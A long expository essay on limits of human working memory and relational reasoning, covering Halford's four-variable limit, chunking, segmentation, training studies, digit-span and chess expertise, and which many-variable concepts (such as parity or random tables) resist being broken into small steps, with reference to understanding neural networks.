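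A combined score correlated at 0.65 with IQ and at 0.48 with a separate measure of working memory, so the shared ability may be closer to general intelligence than to a distinct capacity for relations. Hansell and colleagues also estimated that genetic differences account for 67% of the variation in the combined score. This figure describes differences within their sample, so it does not show whether practice could raise anyone's score. The spread of scores suggests that people's limits differ, so four is best read as a typical limit.

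### Other explanations of the results

The 2005 experiment may partly measure how well people read graphs. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, gave people 15 seconds to look at simple bar graphs, some with only four bars. Each graph contained something improbable, such as a child who got shorter with age or a phone whose battery lasted longer on a more demanding task. About half of the viewers missed it when the relevant bars were far apart, and far fewer did when the bars were close together. For the phones, the proportion who missed it fell from 58% to 32%, although both graphs showed the same numbers.

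Boger and Franconeri conclude that people may be able to extract only one relationship at a time from a graph, which is well below four. If so, a person reading a graph with 16 bars must make a long series of comparisons, and the graph's layout could determine whether they succeed. But their viewers explored freely, while participants in the 2005 experiment had a sentence specifying which comparison to make. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt the exact point at which performance collapsed, and a weaker reason to doubt that there is a limit. Repeating the 2005 experiment with the same interactions presented in words or numbers would help settle the matter.

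Using bar graphs at least avoided one known problem. In an experiment by Ali, people thought aloud while describing six graphs of relationships among three variables. Many who saw line graphs misread them or could not interpret them, but nobody who saw bar graphs made these errors.

Another explanation comes from researchers who work with ACT-R, a computer model of human thought developed by the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues. In this model, attention supplies a fixed amount of activation, which is divided among the items a person is attending to. When there are more items, each receives less activation, so the person retrieves related facts more slowly and makes more mistakes. In this account, a four-way interaction is harder than a three-way one because there is more to attend to, and there is no special limit at four. This would fit the 2005 results if performance had declined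 enough by five factors to leave people guessing.

Halford and colleagues object that activation is not a general measure of task complexity. Anderson's group measured the complexity of equations by counting symbols, which may not reflect how hard they are to process. For example, the two sets of equations compared earlier had the same number of symbols but differed in relational complexity. However, the 1998 paper describes the limit as "soft", which makes the two accounts more similar. Both imply that reasoning becomes unreliable at around four or five related variables. They disagree about whether a person runs out of places or of a resource that could be spread more thinly, and the graph experiment cannot distinguish between these.

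A more basic criticism is that every estimate depends on an assumption about how people do the task. The 2005 count of four is correct only if participants treated a preference as one unit. Halford, Wilson and Phillips say they predicted the effects of complexity on several tasks before anyone had observed them, including a task in which children judge which way a balance will tip. Successful predictions like these are better evidence for the theory than analyses made after the results are known.

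Pascual-Leone, who objected to chunking and segmentation as loopholes, puts adult capacity at seven units. Halford and colleagues answer that he offers no evidence that anyone can process seven dimensions at once. The dispute may be partly about what to count. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments on the difference between Cowan's four units and Pascual-Leone's seven. They considered whether Pascual-Leone's test gives people longer to look at the material, or whether his count includes the mental operations people must keep active as well as the items. In the first three experiments, shortening the presentation did not change the estimated capacity, so longer viewing does not seem to explain the higher number.

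Whether the human limit is three or seven variables matters if most concepts in neural networks involve three to seven interacting variables, because the limit then determines which of them people can grasp. It makes little difference if networks routinely combine dozens of variables in ways that can't be split into simpler parts.

### Understanding a five-dimensional world

In the university's announcement, Halford concluded from the experiment that humans can conceive of at most four dimensions, and that if the world had five, "we would not be able to understand it". Variables correspond to dimensions because any relation among *n* variables can be represented as a set of points in an *n*-dimensional space. A relation among five variables therefore needs five dimensions, and on Halford's account it is too complex for people to process.

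Yet mathematicians routinely work in five, five hundred or *n* dimensions. To find the distance between two points in five dimensions, they square the difference on each coordinate, add the squares and take the square root. All five differences jointly determine the distance, and the relation does not split under the reduction test. But the mathematician only has to add one square at a time to a running total. This works because the total is a new variable that contains all the information about the earlier coordinates needed in the later steps.

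Halford could reply that this is only a procedure, like checking a proportion by doing two divisions. But mathematicians can also explain how high-dimensional spaces behave. A ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 4.19 in three dimensions, 4.93 in four and 5.26 in five. In six dimensions the volume falls to 5.17, and it keeps shrinking towards zero in higher dimensions. Nobody can see this by picturing the balls, but it follows from the fact that going up by two dimensions multiplies the volume by 2π/*n*, where *n* is the new number of dimensions. This factor is less than 1 whenever *n* is 7 or more. Someone who follows the argument can also work out what would happen if the ball were larger. With a radius of 2, the factor becomes 8π/*n*, so the volume keeps growing past twenty dimensions. This is explicit reasoning about how the parts of a concept relate, so it counts as grasping the concept.

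Halford's remark is therefore wrong about five-dimensional space, although he may be right that people cannot picture it. Geometry is manageable in many dimensions because every coordinate plays the same role, so one rule covers all of them. If five variables each affected the others in a different way, no single rule would cover them, and a person would have to consider each combination separately. The invented data in the five-way graphs were closer to this case.

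## Why the limit exists and whether practice raises it

Whether practice could raise the limit depends partly on why the limit exists. Linking more variables may take too many neurons, people may lose track of temporary links between items, or the limit may be a tradeoff for being able to think flexibly about unfamiliar things.

### The cost of linking variables

Halford, Wilson and Phillips built their explanation into a model neural network. The network represents each thing by a vector, a list of numbers that records the activity of a group of units. "A whale is larger than a dolphin" takes three vectors, for "larger than", the whale and the dolphin. A set of binding units links them, with one unit for each combination of one element from each vector. A binding unit's activity is the product of the elements it joins, and the whole array is a tensor product.

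If each vector has *n* elements, a relation with *k* arguments needs *n*ᵏ⁺¹ binding units. The extra 1 is for the vector that stands for the relation itself. With ten elements per vector, each added argument makes the network ten times larger:

| Arguments (*k*) | Binding units when *n* = 10 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 |

This large network can recover any missing part of a fact. For the fact that the whale is larger than the dolphin, it can return either animal when given "larger than" and the other animal. Other facts about size can share the same binding units.

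This arithmetic doesn't explain why the limit is four, because the number of units needed rises by the same factor with each added argument. The limit depends on how many units the brain has available, which the model does not determine. The limit is also not absolute. Halford and colleagues took a network for four arguments, with 16 elements per vector, and deleted 93.75% of its binding units. The remaining 65,536 units, as many as in a complete network for three arguments, still reliably distinguished stored facts from false ones. Halford and colleagues therefore expect people to manage more than four variables at times, with more errors. This may help creative thinkers, who combine relations that nobody yet knows how to simplify, as long as they check the results afterwards.

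A design that needs fewer units weakens the explanation. The network could link each thing only to its role, for instance the whale to "larger" and the dolphin to "smaller". A fact with four arguments then needs 40 binding units, not 100,000. Each fact needs its own set of units, or the network would mix up who did what in different facts. Even so, by Halford and colleagues' formulas, this design needs fewer units in total until the network stores about 2,500 facts. A person reasoning about a new situation has only a few facts in mind, so the large number of units the tensor product needs is a better explanation of limits on a large store of knowledge than of limits on working memory. Halford and colleagues reply that the role-based design lacks some properties of relational knowledge.

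Another model, by Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde, does give a numerical limit. In it, neurons that represent a thing and its role fire at the same moment in a repeating cycle, and different pairs fire at different moments. Only about five distinct moments fit into one cycle, which is enough for a relation and its four arguments. Up to ten can fit if some confusion between them is acceptable.

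Under the tensor-product account, each additional argument takes ten times as many units, so practice would have to free a great many units to raise the limit. Halford and colleagues treat capacity as essentially constant over short periods, apart from the effects of factors such as drugs and time of day, although they think it grows during childhood.

### Links that people lose

Oberauer's experiments suggest that the limit is on bindings, in this case the links between words and their positions. Participants saw a list of words, one per second, then chose the word that had been in a given frame from a mix of listed and new words. They did much worse when more of the options came from the list, but adding new words made little difference. People therefore mostly remembered which words had been on the list but lost track of where each had been.

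One version of the experiment drew on 1,198 nouns, so the words that were not on the list were usually unfamiliar. The other reused the same 16 words, so people had to distinguish the current list from recent ones. Memory for the words themselves was worse in the second version, but it did not clearly decline in either version as lists grew from two words to eight. Oberauer analysed the results with two statistical models, one that treats a memory as either present or absent and one that treats it as stronger or weaker. Both models showed memory for positions falling steadily as lists grew. For the words themselves, the first model showed a slight fall that could be chance, and the second model showed a slight rise.

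Long-term memory might have helped people recognise the words, which could hide a limit on items in addition to the one on bindings. Oberauer accepts this but argues that a hidden limit would not explain why people do badly on ordinary working-memory tests. A harder problem is that people do forget items in other experiments, such as those with coloured shapes. Oberauer suggests that when a binding weakens, people recall a blend of several items, which is easy to mistake for something that was never there.

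A limit on temporary bindings should not apply to permanent ones. Someone who has memorized which word goes where no longer has to hold the connection in working memory. So practice should help with the pairings a person has practised, without increasing the number of new bindings they can hold at once. The experiments show what people lose, but not why they can keep so few bindings.

### The price of flexibility

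Frankland, Webb and Cohen propose in *No Coincidence, George* that the limits George Miller described arise because people reuse the same mental codes to represent many different things. The title refers to Miller's suspicion that the number seven kept appearing in these limits by coincidence.

A person who used a separate code for every combination of ten colours and ten places would need 100 codes to represent coloured squares. With separate codes for colours and places, they would need only 20, and could immediately represent a combination they had never seen. But a red square on the left and a green one on the right would activate the same four codes as a green square on the left and a red one on the right, so the person has to bind each colour to its place. Similar things also have similar codes, which helps someone who knows that red berries are poisonous to be wary of orange ones,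 but makes red and orange easier to confuse.

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, worked out the exact trade-off between identification and generalisation for a simple system that treats two things as similar if they are within a certain distance and cannot compare things further apart. Let *b* be the chance that two random things count as similar. In the identification test, the system sees two items, then one of them again, and has to say which it was. It can go wrong only if the other item also counts as similar, and then it guesses right half the time, so its accuracy is 1 − *b*/2. In the generalisation test, it sees something new and has to say which of the two items is closer. It knows the answer if exactly one item is within range, which has probability 2*b*(1 − *b*), and otherwise it guesses, so its accuracy is ½ + *b*(1 − *b*).

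When there are more items, the system has to guess among all those that count as similar. The formulas give these results:

| Chance that two things count as similar (*b*) | Generalisation, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 4 items | Identification, 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 86% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 47% | 25% |

A system that never treats two things as similar identifies any number of items perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones. The system that generalises best, with *b* at one half, identifies items correctly less than half the time when there are four. The formulas do not depend on the system's size, so adding neurons would not remove this trade-off. Nurisso and colleagues also found it in trained networks, including large models that process both images and text.

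The decline is gradual, so this account does not predict a sharp limit at four either. In a longer version of the argument, Frankland, Webb and colleagues ran simulations tuned for generalisation and found a capacity of about 2.5 bits, enough to tell apart five or six equally likely items, which is between Cowan's four and Miller's seven. The trade-off also depends on noise, since a system that measured similarity perfectly could do both tasks well. But very little noise is enough. An early version of the simulations had no deliberate noise, and the trade-off still appeared because the computer rounded its numbers.

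These simulations cover remembering and identifying things, not reasoning about how variables interact. The account extends to reasoning only if considering several variables together also requires keeping their codes apart, which is plausible, but the simulations don't establish it.

If the account is right, people can avoid interference by dealing with one thing at a time, or by practising a frequent combination until they have a dedicated code for it. Dedicated codes let a skilled driver hold a conversation while driving, and they may also explain why people who practise recoding digits into familiar units can remember very long strings. But these codes take a long time to build and are of little use outside the practised task, so Frankland and colleagues would expect training to produce large gains on the trained task and small ones elsewhere.

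### What working memory training achieves

The best-known summary of the working memory training studies is a 2016 meta-analysis of 87 studies by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) gives its main results. On tasks much like the ones they had practised, trained people outscored people who had done another activity by about 0.8 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 79% of the comparison group. On other working memory tests the advantage was about 0.3 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 62%. On reasoning, reading comprehension and arithmetic it was below 0.1, or close to zero.

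Early results were more promising. In one study, people trained for up to 19 days on a task that involved tracking two streams of information at once. They then scored higher on an intelligence test than people who had not trained, and those who trained longer gained more. Later researchers gave some comparison groups a different task, so that expecting to improve could not explain a difference. In one of these studies, people got 44% better at the training task over 20 days, but their scores on a different memory test and an intelligence test improved no more than those of the comparison groups.

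Newer meta-analyses support the view that training helps only modestly. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) pooled 52 comparisons with 3,737 people and found that training gave an advantage of 0.18 standard deviations on working memory tests unlike the training task. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (2024) combined six earlier meta-analyses and also found a small gain. If the standard deviation of people's capacity is about one chunk, an advantage of 0.18 would be less than a fifth of a chunk, and even that may reflect better test-taking strategies.

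One recent trial is more encouraging. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026) reports that six sessions improved children's working memory and exact calculation, but not their estimation. The trial had only 89 children split into three groups, so it is too small to outweigh the larger body of evidence.

Hagemann and colleagues found evidence that reasoning depends on working memory. They gave 60 people an intelligence test while some of them also did a second task that occupied the processing part of working memory. The extra load lowered scores, although it accounted for only 15% of the differences between people. A very small gain in capacity might therefore have too little effect on reasoning for the training studies to detect. If training does not improve reasoning, that would not show that reasoning is independent of working memory.

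The closest test of relational reasoning comes from *Experimental investigation of training schedule on home-based working memory training* (2023), a trial with healthy older adults. After sixteen sessions, trained participants had improved greatly on the practised tasks. Both they and the comparison group had improved on a test of abstract relational reasoning, probably because everyone had taken the test before.

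These training results are compatible with all three explanations, but they make it unlikely that general exercises could raise someone's limit from four variables to five. They provide much less evidence about whether a person could learn a particular complicated concept by studying it.

### Capacity and learning new relations

Working memory may limit people more while they are learning a relation than once they know it. Chuderski and Chuderska (2013) tested this with 237 adults in *How working memory capacity constrains the learning of relational concepts*. Each problem showed six strings of four letters that followed a rule and three that broke it, and participants had to write down the rule. For example, OEEO, LSSL and BVVB follow the rule that the two outer letters match, the two middle letters match, and the outer letters differ from the middle ones. The researchers classified the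 rules by how many letters they thought people had to compare at once.

Participants earned 75.0% of the available marks on binary rules, 34.8% on ternary rules and 24.5% on quaternary rules. The low ternary score is surprising under Halford's theory, which puts ternary relations within most adults' capacity. The score fits better with a model by Leonidas Doumas, John Hummel and Catherine Sandhofer, in which each role in an unfamiliar relation takes up two places in working memory, one for the role and one for the thing that fills it. Learning a binary relation therefore takes four places and learning a ternary one takes six. Once people have learned the relation, each role and the thing that fills it need only one place between them.

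The two theories also differ on which rules should depend most on working memory capacity. If Halford is right, it should be quaternary rules, which only people with above-average capacity could learn. In the Doumas model, it should be binary rules, because the others overload nearly everyone. The correlation between capacity and success was 0.66 for binary rules, 0.63 for ternary and 0.48 for quaternary, which favours the Doumas model. However, low scores on the quaternary rules left less room for people to differ. An earlier study by Stephan Lewandowsky, which used simpler concepts, found that capacity mattered about equally at every level of complexity.

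A more serious objection concerns how the rules were classified. One of the ternary examples covers strings such as ZEZZ and LLUL, in which one of the two middle letters differs from the other three. Since each string contains only two different letters, the same rule can be stated as "the outer letters match and the middle letters differ", which takes two separate comparisons of a pair. The quaternary example similarly reduces to one comparison of a pair and one of three letters. Halford's own measure assumes the least demanding strategy, so by that measure both rules are simpler than their labels. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to find a rule without help, but it is weaker evidence about how many variables people can consider once they have a good description of the rule.

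Practice helped when the underlying structure stayed the same. After the letter problems, participants attempted a second set that applied the same rules to odd and even digits. They averaged 1.77 out of 5 at each level, compared with 1.34 for 79 people who had not done the letter problems. People with more working memory capacity also carried over slightly more of what they had learned. But none of the participants were taught, and many of those who never found the rule behind ZEZZ and LLUL could probably have understood it quickly if someone had explained it.

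## Chunking and segmentation as ways to handle more than four variables

A good explanation of an unfamiliar rule helps by reducing the number of things the learner must relate at once, and people can also reduce that number themselves. Many familiar concepts involve more than four variables. Halford and colleagues propose that people manage them by recoding several variables as one (conceptual chunking) or by working through them in steps (segmentation).

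### From velocity to force

Velocity is distance divided by time, so it relates three variables, but a driver who reads 60 km/h off a dial deals with only one. The reading is the same whether the car covers 60 km in one hour or 120 km in two, and the driver doesn't need to know which.

Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time the change takes. It relates four variables if each velocity counts as one. Someone used to thinking of acceleration as a single quantity can understand force as mass times acceleration, which relates only three variables. Without chunks, the formula for force would be F = M(s₂/t₂ − s₁/t₁)/t. Here s₁ and t₁ are the distance and time that give the first velocity, s₂ and t₂ give the second, and t is the time between them.

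| Concept | Formula with chunks | Variables with chunks | Variables without chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | V = s/t | 3 | 3 |
| Acceleration | A = (V₂ − V₁)/t | 4 | 6 |
| Force | F = MA | 3 | 7 |

A student who learns the concepts in this order reaches a relation among seven variables without ever considering more than four together. Halford and colleagues give three rules for how chunks work:

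1. A chunk acts as a single entity, either as one of the things in a relation or as the relation itself.
2. A person cannot represent relations between the items inside a chunk.
3. A person can represent relations between the chunk and other items or chunks.

Chunking loses no information when one of the variables never changes. If Jenny is the mother of Tom, Mary and Jill, and no other mother is involved, a person can replace "is the mother of" with "is a child of Jenny", which has only one variable, the child. Usually, though, chunking makes some of the relations between variables inaccessible. Suppose a 1,000 kg car is travelling at 10 metres per second, measured as 20 metres in 2 seconds. Five seconds later it is travelling at 30 metres per second, measured as 60 metres in 2 seconds. The acceleration is 4 metres per second squared and the force is 4,000 newtons. A person who knows only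 the acceleration, and not the distances and times behind it, cannot work out what the force would have been if the second distance had been 80 metres.

Someone who knows how the chunks were built can work it out. The second velocity would be 40 metres per second, so the acceleration would be 6 and the force 6,000 newtons. None of these steps relates more than four variables, so Halford and colleagues describe the hidden relations as only temporarily inaccessible. Chunking need not stop a person from grasping a concept, as long as they can unpack the chunks.

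These chunks work because acceleration depends on the distances and times only through the two velocities. Doubling both the distance and the time used to measure a velocity leaves that velocity, and therefore the acceleration, unchanged. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips describe the chunk "60" as standing for a whole class of cases, such as 60 km in one hour and 120 km in two. The chunk is not enough to answer questions whose answers differ within that class. Working out how much fuel the car used, for example, also requires the distance.

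Chunking also takes time to learn, because a person needs repeated experience of the same elements forming the same chunk. Experimenters who want to prevent chunking may therefore ask about the heights of John, Tom and Peter, since people are familiar with height but have never learned the order of these three.

### Working in steps

Adding 4,687 and 2,945 on paper shows how segmentation works. Even the first digit of the answer can depend on all eight digits being added. For example, 4,999 + 2,000 is 6,999, but 4,999 + 2,001 is 7,000. People can still add one column at a time, because the carried digit contains everything the next column needs from the columns to its right. Adding two digits and a carried 1 relates at most four variables, and a person can split that into two smaller sums.

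Children develop ways of counting and ordering things partly by themselves, but adults generally have to teach them to add numbers with several digits. Halford and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of planning the steps, which also made the puzzle about the days of the week so hard. Someone who can't represent the whole task won't find the steps, however easy each one is, and so needs a teacher. Halford and colleagues point out that teaching is available for only a small share of the tasks people face.

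Devising the procedure takes the most effort. Once one person has found the steps, millions can learn them, and a machine could also supply them. The ceiling argument depends on whether learners can then understand why the steps work. With addition they can, because the only principle is that ten units make one ten, ten tens make one hundred, and so on. The principle is the same in every column, so a learner doesn't have to represent eight digits to understand it. If each step followed a different principle, a learner might carry out the procedure perfectly without understanding why it works.

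Glenda Andrews and Halford's experiments with towers of coloured blocks provide some evidence that segmentation itself makes tasks easier. Young children found it easier to build a tower from instructions than to say in advance which of two blocks would be higher. The researchers also varied how many relations a child had to consider in a single decision, while keeping the format of the task the same. This number accounted for most of the variation in performance. Once they allowed for it, building had no significant advantage over predicting, which suggests that handling real blocks was not what made building easier.

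### Falling back on a simpler version

People who can neither chunk a problem nor divide it into steps may deal with a simpler problem instead. Halford and colleagues compare them to a researcher who runs an experiment with three factors but analyses only two at a time. The researcher will be right about the effect of each factor and every two-way interaction, but will miss the three-way interaction.

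The bakery ratings show how hard this mistake can be to notice. A baker who considered only two factors at a time would never misjudge a cake's score by more than half a point, but would think that freezing harms every cake equally. Freezing actually harms some cakes twice as much as others, so the baker could easily freeze the wrong ones.

The same thing could happen to people who study a neural network. They might find a simple rule that agrees with the network nearly all the time and believe they had grasped its concept. The simple quantities that physicists extracted from the top-quark network also match it only partly, although the physicists knew that the network was more accurate.

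### The runner who remembered 79 digits

A student known as S.F. could at first repeat about seven digits, like most people. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, as *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reported. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) described his practice, which took about an hour a day, two to five days a week. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and S.F. repeated them in order and then described what he had been thinking.

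For the first few days he mostly rehearsed the digits silently, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped. He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to treat groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages and dates for groups that could not be times, remembering 896 as a very old man, aged 89.6.

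Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation with specially chosen lists of digits. When none of the groups could be running times, S.F.'s average span fell by 20%. He avoided a larger fall by improvising. For example, he remembered 564 as a 6:04 mile and noted that he had converted it. When all the digits could form running times, his span rose by 27%.

Larger chunks explain only part of the improvement. Four groups of four digits make 16, but S.F. reached about 80. He had trouble keeping more than four groups in order, so he arranged them in clusters and later grouped the clusters. By the end he was remembering about 22 groups in a hierarchy with at least three levels. He held most of the digits in long-term memory. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before repeating a list, he lost little except the last few digits, and at the end of a session he could recall more than 90%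 of all the digits he had heard.

S.F.'s working memory capacity doesn't seem to have grown. After three months of practice with digits, he could still repeat only about six consonants. His groups almost always contained three or four digits, and he never clustered more than four groups. Chase and Ericsson concluded that people can reliably hold only three or four units, and they found similarly small groups in published accounts of expert mental calculators. Another runner who learned S.F.'s method was slightly ahead of S.F.'s progress after about 75 hours.

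S.F.'s achievement tells us less about reasoning, because random digits don't interact, so he never had to work out how one digit changed the effect of another. Halford, Wilson and Phillips point out that remembering a list in order requires only a binary relation between each item and its position, however long the list is. The case is good evidence that practice can get around a limit on storage, but it does not show that practice can enable a person to consider five variables together.

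### What chess players see

Chess comes closer to reasoning, because the pieces attack and defend one another. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

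Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces rather than having a better memory in general. A master who can hold about five chunks and recalls 20 or more pieces must be using chunks of four or five pieces each. To find the boundaries between chunks, the researchers also asked the players to copy positions that stayed in view, and assumed that each glance took in one chunk. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces seen in the same glance, so the researchers treated longer pauses in the memory test as chunk boundaries.

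They suggested that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to find the pieces in long-term memory. Finding each piece would take only a few hundred milliseconds. If this is right, an expert can usually retrieve the relations inside a familiar chunk almost at once.

Stronger players turned out to have a small advantage in remembering random positions too. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players remembered more than the weakest in all but the 1973 study, which had only three players. The advantage was about one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale of chess ratings, compared with about five extra pieces in real positions. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes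 across fields of expertise*, found that experts in various fields, including music and computer programming, remembered more scrambled material in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and memory was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies with weak results.

This correction strengthens the case for chunking. A few familiar groups of pieces will appear in a random position by chance, and a player who knows more groups will recognise more of them. Gobet and Simon found the same effect in a computer model, which recalled more of the random positions as it learned more chunks from real games. The result is harder to explain by experts' general understanding of the game, because a random position has no strategy to understand.

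It is less clear how much these skills help people grasp concepts. According to Chase and Simon, "fast, unconscious perceptual processing" comes to replace the slow, deliberate deduction a player once used to find moves. A master can therefore use a pattern without thinking about how its pieces relate. Most masters could probably explain the pattern if asked, since players often learn chess through talk of attack and defence. They might not be able to explain patterns from other sources, such as those researchers have extracted from the chess program AlphaZero.

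### Paper, diagrams and software

People also use things outside the head to manage complicated problems, most simply to store information. Someone doing a long sum on paper doesn't have to remember the digits already written down, and a child building a tower doesn't have to remember the order of the blocks.

Algebra lets a person group variables as well as store them. To find the mass from F = M(s₂/t₂ − s₁/t₁)/t, a person multiplies both sides by t and then divides by everything in the brackets, which gives M = Ft/(s₂/t₂ − s₁/t₁). The formula has seven variables, but at each step the person can treat the brackets as one thing. The brackets are in effect a chunk on paper, with the advantage that their contents stay visible, so the person can check at any time what would happen if one of the distances were larger.

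Diagrams can put the things a person needs to compare close together, which helped viewers in the graph-reading experiments notice improbable data. But viewers still have to combine the information themselves. For example, the graphs in *How many variables can humans process?* showed all the ratings but not the differences between them.

A participant with paper could have written down every difference. Calculating a five-way interaction among factors with two values each takes 31 easy subtractions, which a computer can do instantly. The result would show that the five factors interact and how strongly, but putting the interaction into words is harder. If the time of day were the fifth factor in the bakery, we would say that the time of day changes how hunger changes how icing changes how flavour changes the preference for fresh cake. Anyone can write that sentence and check it against the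 numbers, but using it to reason about a new case without going back to the numbers is much harder, and paper does little to help.

Software can also break a relation into graphs that are easy to read. Suppose an output depends on six inputs, each with ten possible values. A program can graph the output against any two inputs while holding the other four fixed, so each graph relates only three variables. But there are 10,000 such graphs for every pair of inputs. If the graphs change in a regular way, for instance if raising a third input always shifts the whole graph up by the same amount, a person can look at a few and understand the rest. Without such a regularity, a person could look up any graph but never be able to say how the six inputs work together.

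Nobody seems to have measured precisely how far such aids extend the limit. An informal essay, *The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, suggests that people can build theories only from ideas that require them to hold four to ten chunks at once. The essay presents the figure of ten, which allows for the help of writing things down, as a guess. It also argues that nobody could invent an idea that required considering 30 moving parts at once without first finding a way to think of it as having fewer. On this view, much of the progress in a field comes from better explanations, which let people treat a cluster of ideas as a single chunk. The concept of force fits this description, since physics students today learn velocity and acceleration as ready-made concepts.

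Paper and software help people search for such simplifications by letting them try many groupings of the variables and check each against the data. The search can succeed only if some grouping keeps the information that later steps need, as velocity does in calculating acceleration and the carried digit does in addition.

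## Which many-variable concepts resist being broken down

Whether such a grouping exists depends on more than the number of variables that interact. A person can work out and explain some concepts that combine eight variables at once, but there are others that nobody could summarise even though they never combine more than two at a time.

### Eight switches and one light

Suppose a hallway light has eight switches, and flipping any of them changes whether the light is on. If the light is off when every switch is down, it is on whenever an odd number of switches are up. Mathematicians call this rule parity. The light depends on all eight switches, so someone who knows the positions of only seven cannot tell whether it is on.

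The reduction test can't split this relation at all. The complete record has 256 rows, one for each combination of switch settings, and nine columns, one for each switch and one for the light. If you leave out any one column, the other eight take every possible combination of values. Lists with fewer columns therefore exclude no combinations, and rejoining them would produce all 512 possible rows, half of them false.

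Yet anyone can walk down the hallway and keep track of whether the number of raised switches so far is odd or even. Each step relates only three variables: the old running value, the next switch and the new running value. The running value is a new variable, like the running total in the five-dimensional distance calculation, and the reduction test splits a relation only into relations among its original variables. Event names such as JTS are also new variables, but a person has to consider all the parts of an event together to name it, while the running value can be updated one switch at a time.

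A person who uses this method can also explain the concept, for example by saying that flipping two switches leaves the light unchanged and that a ninth switch would not make the rule harder. People can grasp the parity of eight switches even though its interaction order is eight, far above the limit of three or four suggested by the graph experiment.

Parity can be broken down in more than one way. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) gives the example of multiplying eight numbers in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs until one number is left. If every number is either 1 or −1, the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1, so this method computes parity. Keeping a running product always gives the same answer. As *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) points out, inputs and outputs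 therefore need not reveal which sequence of steps produced them. A person could find a good way to understand what a network computes and still be wrong about how the network computes it.

### A table filled in by coin tosses

Now suppose a coin toss decides, for each of the 256 combinations of eight switches, whether the light will be on. A person can still find the answer in small steps. They look at the first switch, which leaves 128 combinations, then the second, which leaves 64, and so on until the eighth leaves one. They can also find out what would happen if any switch were different.

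Almost no table made this way has a summary much shorter than itself. Recording a table takes 256 binary digits, and there are too few descriptions of 246 digits or fewer to cover even one in 500 of the possible tables. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who later co-wrote the chess studies, wrote of any structure without redundancy, "We can exhibit it, but we cannot describe it by a simpler structure." He contrasted such structures with an eight-by-eight grid of letters built from repeated blocks, which he could describe with 35 symbols instead of 64.

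The random table is weak evidence for a limit that applies to humans and not to machines. Its entries follow no pattern, so a person who has memorised it has nothing left to understand, and a machine could not summarise it either. A machine could store a somewhat larger table, but one for 100 switches would have about 10³⁰ entries, too many to store. No neural network could learn it either, because seeing some entries would give no information about the others.

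### A hundred people and 4,950 pairs

The third example falls between these two. A manager chooses a team from 100 people, and each pair has a score for how well or badly the two work together. There are 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. A team's quality is the sum of its pairs' scores, so a team of ten has 45 scores to add.

Adding Ann to the team has a different effect if Ben is already on it, but the way Ben changes Ann's effect does not depend on Carla. The interaction order is therefore two, well within human capacity, and adding up the scores is also easy. But the manager may not be able to find a small set of intermediate results that makes the whole system easy to grasp. After deciding on the first 50 people, a manager who wants to know what each of the others would contribute needs 50 totals, one for each remaining person, whereas parity needed only one running value. If the scores follow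 no pattern, none of these totals can replace another.

If each pair's score were the product of the two people's ratings for patience, the manager would need to track only the combined patience of everyone chosen so far. Multiplying that total by a new person's rating would give the sum of that person's scores with the rest of the team. A hundred ratings would replace the 4,950 scores, and the manager could explain why a team was good. Without such a pattern, the manager could fully explain a team's quality only by listing its scores.

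A network can learn a pairwise system of 100 switches because the system has only 4,950 numbers, one for each pair, far fewer than the entries in a random table for the same switches. The pairwise system is therefore a better example than the random table of a concept that machines could use but people could not grasp.

### Small steps always exist

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's size, is a combination of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. The number of simpler functions also grows no faster than some power of the input's size. The proof relies on the fact that any efficient computation can run on a circuit of simple logic gates, each with only a few inputs.

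A trained neural network computes its outputs efficiently, mostly by multiplying and adding, so each output breaks down into steps that a schoolchild could do. Even a function that no computer can calculate efficiently breaks down if it has a finite number of possible inputs, because a person can look up the answer one variable at a time, as in the random table. The second premise of the ceiling argument would therefore be false if it meant only that some useful concepts can't be broken down into small steps.

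The breakdown has other costs:

| Concept | Inputs that interact | Steps for one case | What a person has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of eight switches | 8 | 7 | One rule |
| Random table for eight switches | Usually 8 | 8 | 256 entries |
| Pair scores for 100 people | 2 | Up to 4,950 | 4,950 scores |

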